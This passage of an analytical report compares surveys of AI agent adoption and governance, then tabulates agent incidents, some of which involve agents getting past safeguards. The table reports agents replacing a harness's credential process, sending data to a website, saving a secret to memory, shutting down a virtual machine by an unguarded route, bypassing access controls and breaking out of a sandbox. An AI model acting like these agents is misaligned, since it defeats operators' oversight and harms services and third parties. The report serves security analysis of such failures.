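Even the share of organisations that use agents is uncertain. PwC's 79% covers organisations already using them. VentureBeat reports that 85% of the enterprise customers Cisco surveyed had pilot programmes, but only 5% had moved agents into production. An article on longform.social cites figures from the research firm ETR showing that 37% of organisations had agents in use or in testing and 3% had broad security controls designed for agents, but the article does not give the sample.

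These surveys evidently count different things, and a small trial in one department may count as "using agents" in one survey but not in another. VentureBeat infers from Cisco's figures that most pilots lack the controls production systems usually have. That may be true, but Cisco's figures cover the stage of deployment, not the controls in place.

Code review is a useful comparison because developers have had review gates for decades. SonarSource, which sells a tool for checking code, surveyed 1,100 developers. According to TechTarget, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing. People do not reliably use an available gate even when they distrust the code, so a company that wants every change reviewed should have the code repository enforce the review.

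CrowdStrike's AIDR paper cites a 2025 IBM report that found 61% of organisations with AI governance policies said they lacked the technology to enforce them. Woodruff cites another Cloud Security Alliance survey that found only 26% of organisations had such policies at all. A company can therefore count as "governed" in a survey even if nothing in its systems would stop an AI agent from changing its own security policy.

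Speed is unlikely to explain the low use of automatic gates. Woodruff describes a Microsoft team's toolkit that checks agents' actions against fixed rules, without a language model. In a test with 11 agents over 11 days, it made more than 7,000 decisions, each in under a millisecond. Making about 640 decisions a day would take up much of a human reviewer's time. Woodruff does not report how many of the toolkit's decisions were wrong.

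### The incidents side by side

In the table, a gate means any decision by a rule, a model or a person that should have come before the action. Microsoft's failures all happened before its redesign.

| Case | Quality of the source | Did a security policy change? | Was a sandbox present? | Was a gate present? | How did the operator find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's agent | Poor: a vendor's anecdote, with conflicting press accounts | Yes, according to VentureBeat; unclear from SiliconANGLE | Not reported | Not reported | By accident |
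| Hundred agents in Slack | Poor, for the same reasons | No change reported | Not reported | None on the handover | After the commit |
| Microsoft: agent obtained a credential | Good: the operator's own account | No, but the agent replaced the harness's credential process | None separating the agent from its harness | A researcher completed the login | Not reported |
| Microsoft: image sent to a website | Good | No | No effective network limit | Only a prompt instruction | Not reported |
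| Microsoft: secret saved to memory | Good | No | None that would have helped | None on what the agent could remember | Not reported |
| Microsoft: virtual machine shut down | Good | No | None that would have helped | Yes, but it did not cover the route the agent took | Not reported |
| AWS: Kiro outage | Fair: anonymous employees, with a partial dispute by Amazon | No change reported | Not reported | Second approval normally required, but not in this case | Not reported; the service was down for 13 hours |
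| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Good: reports by OpenAI and METR | Not reported, though agents bypassed access controls | Yes, but it failed | None on the agents' own channel | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its agents |
| Google, Meta and Anthropic tests | Fair: company statements reported by the press | Not reported | Internet access left open by mistake | Not reported | Not reported |
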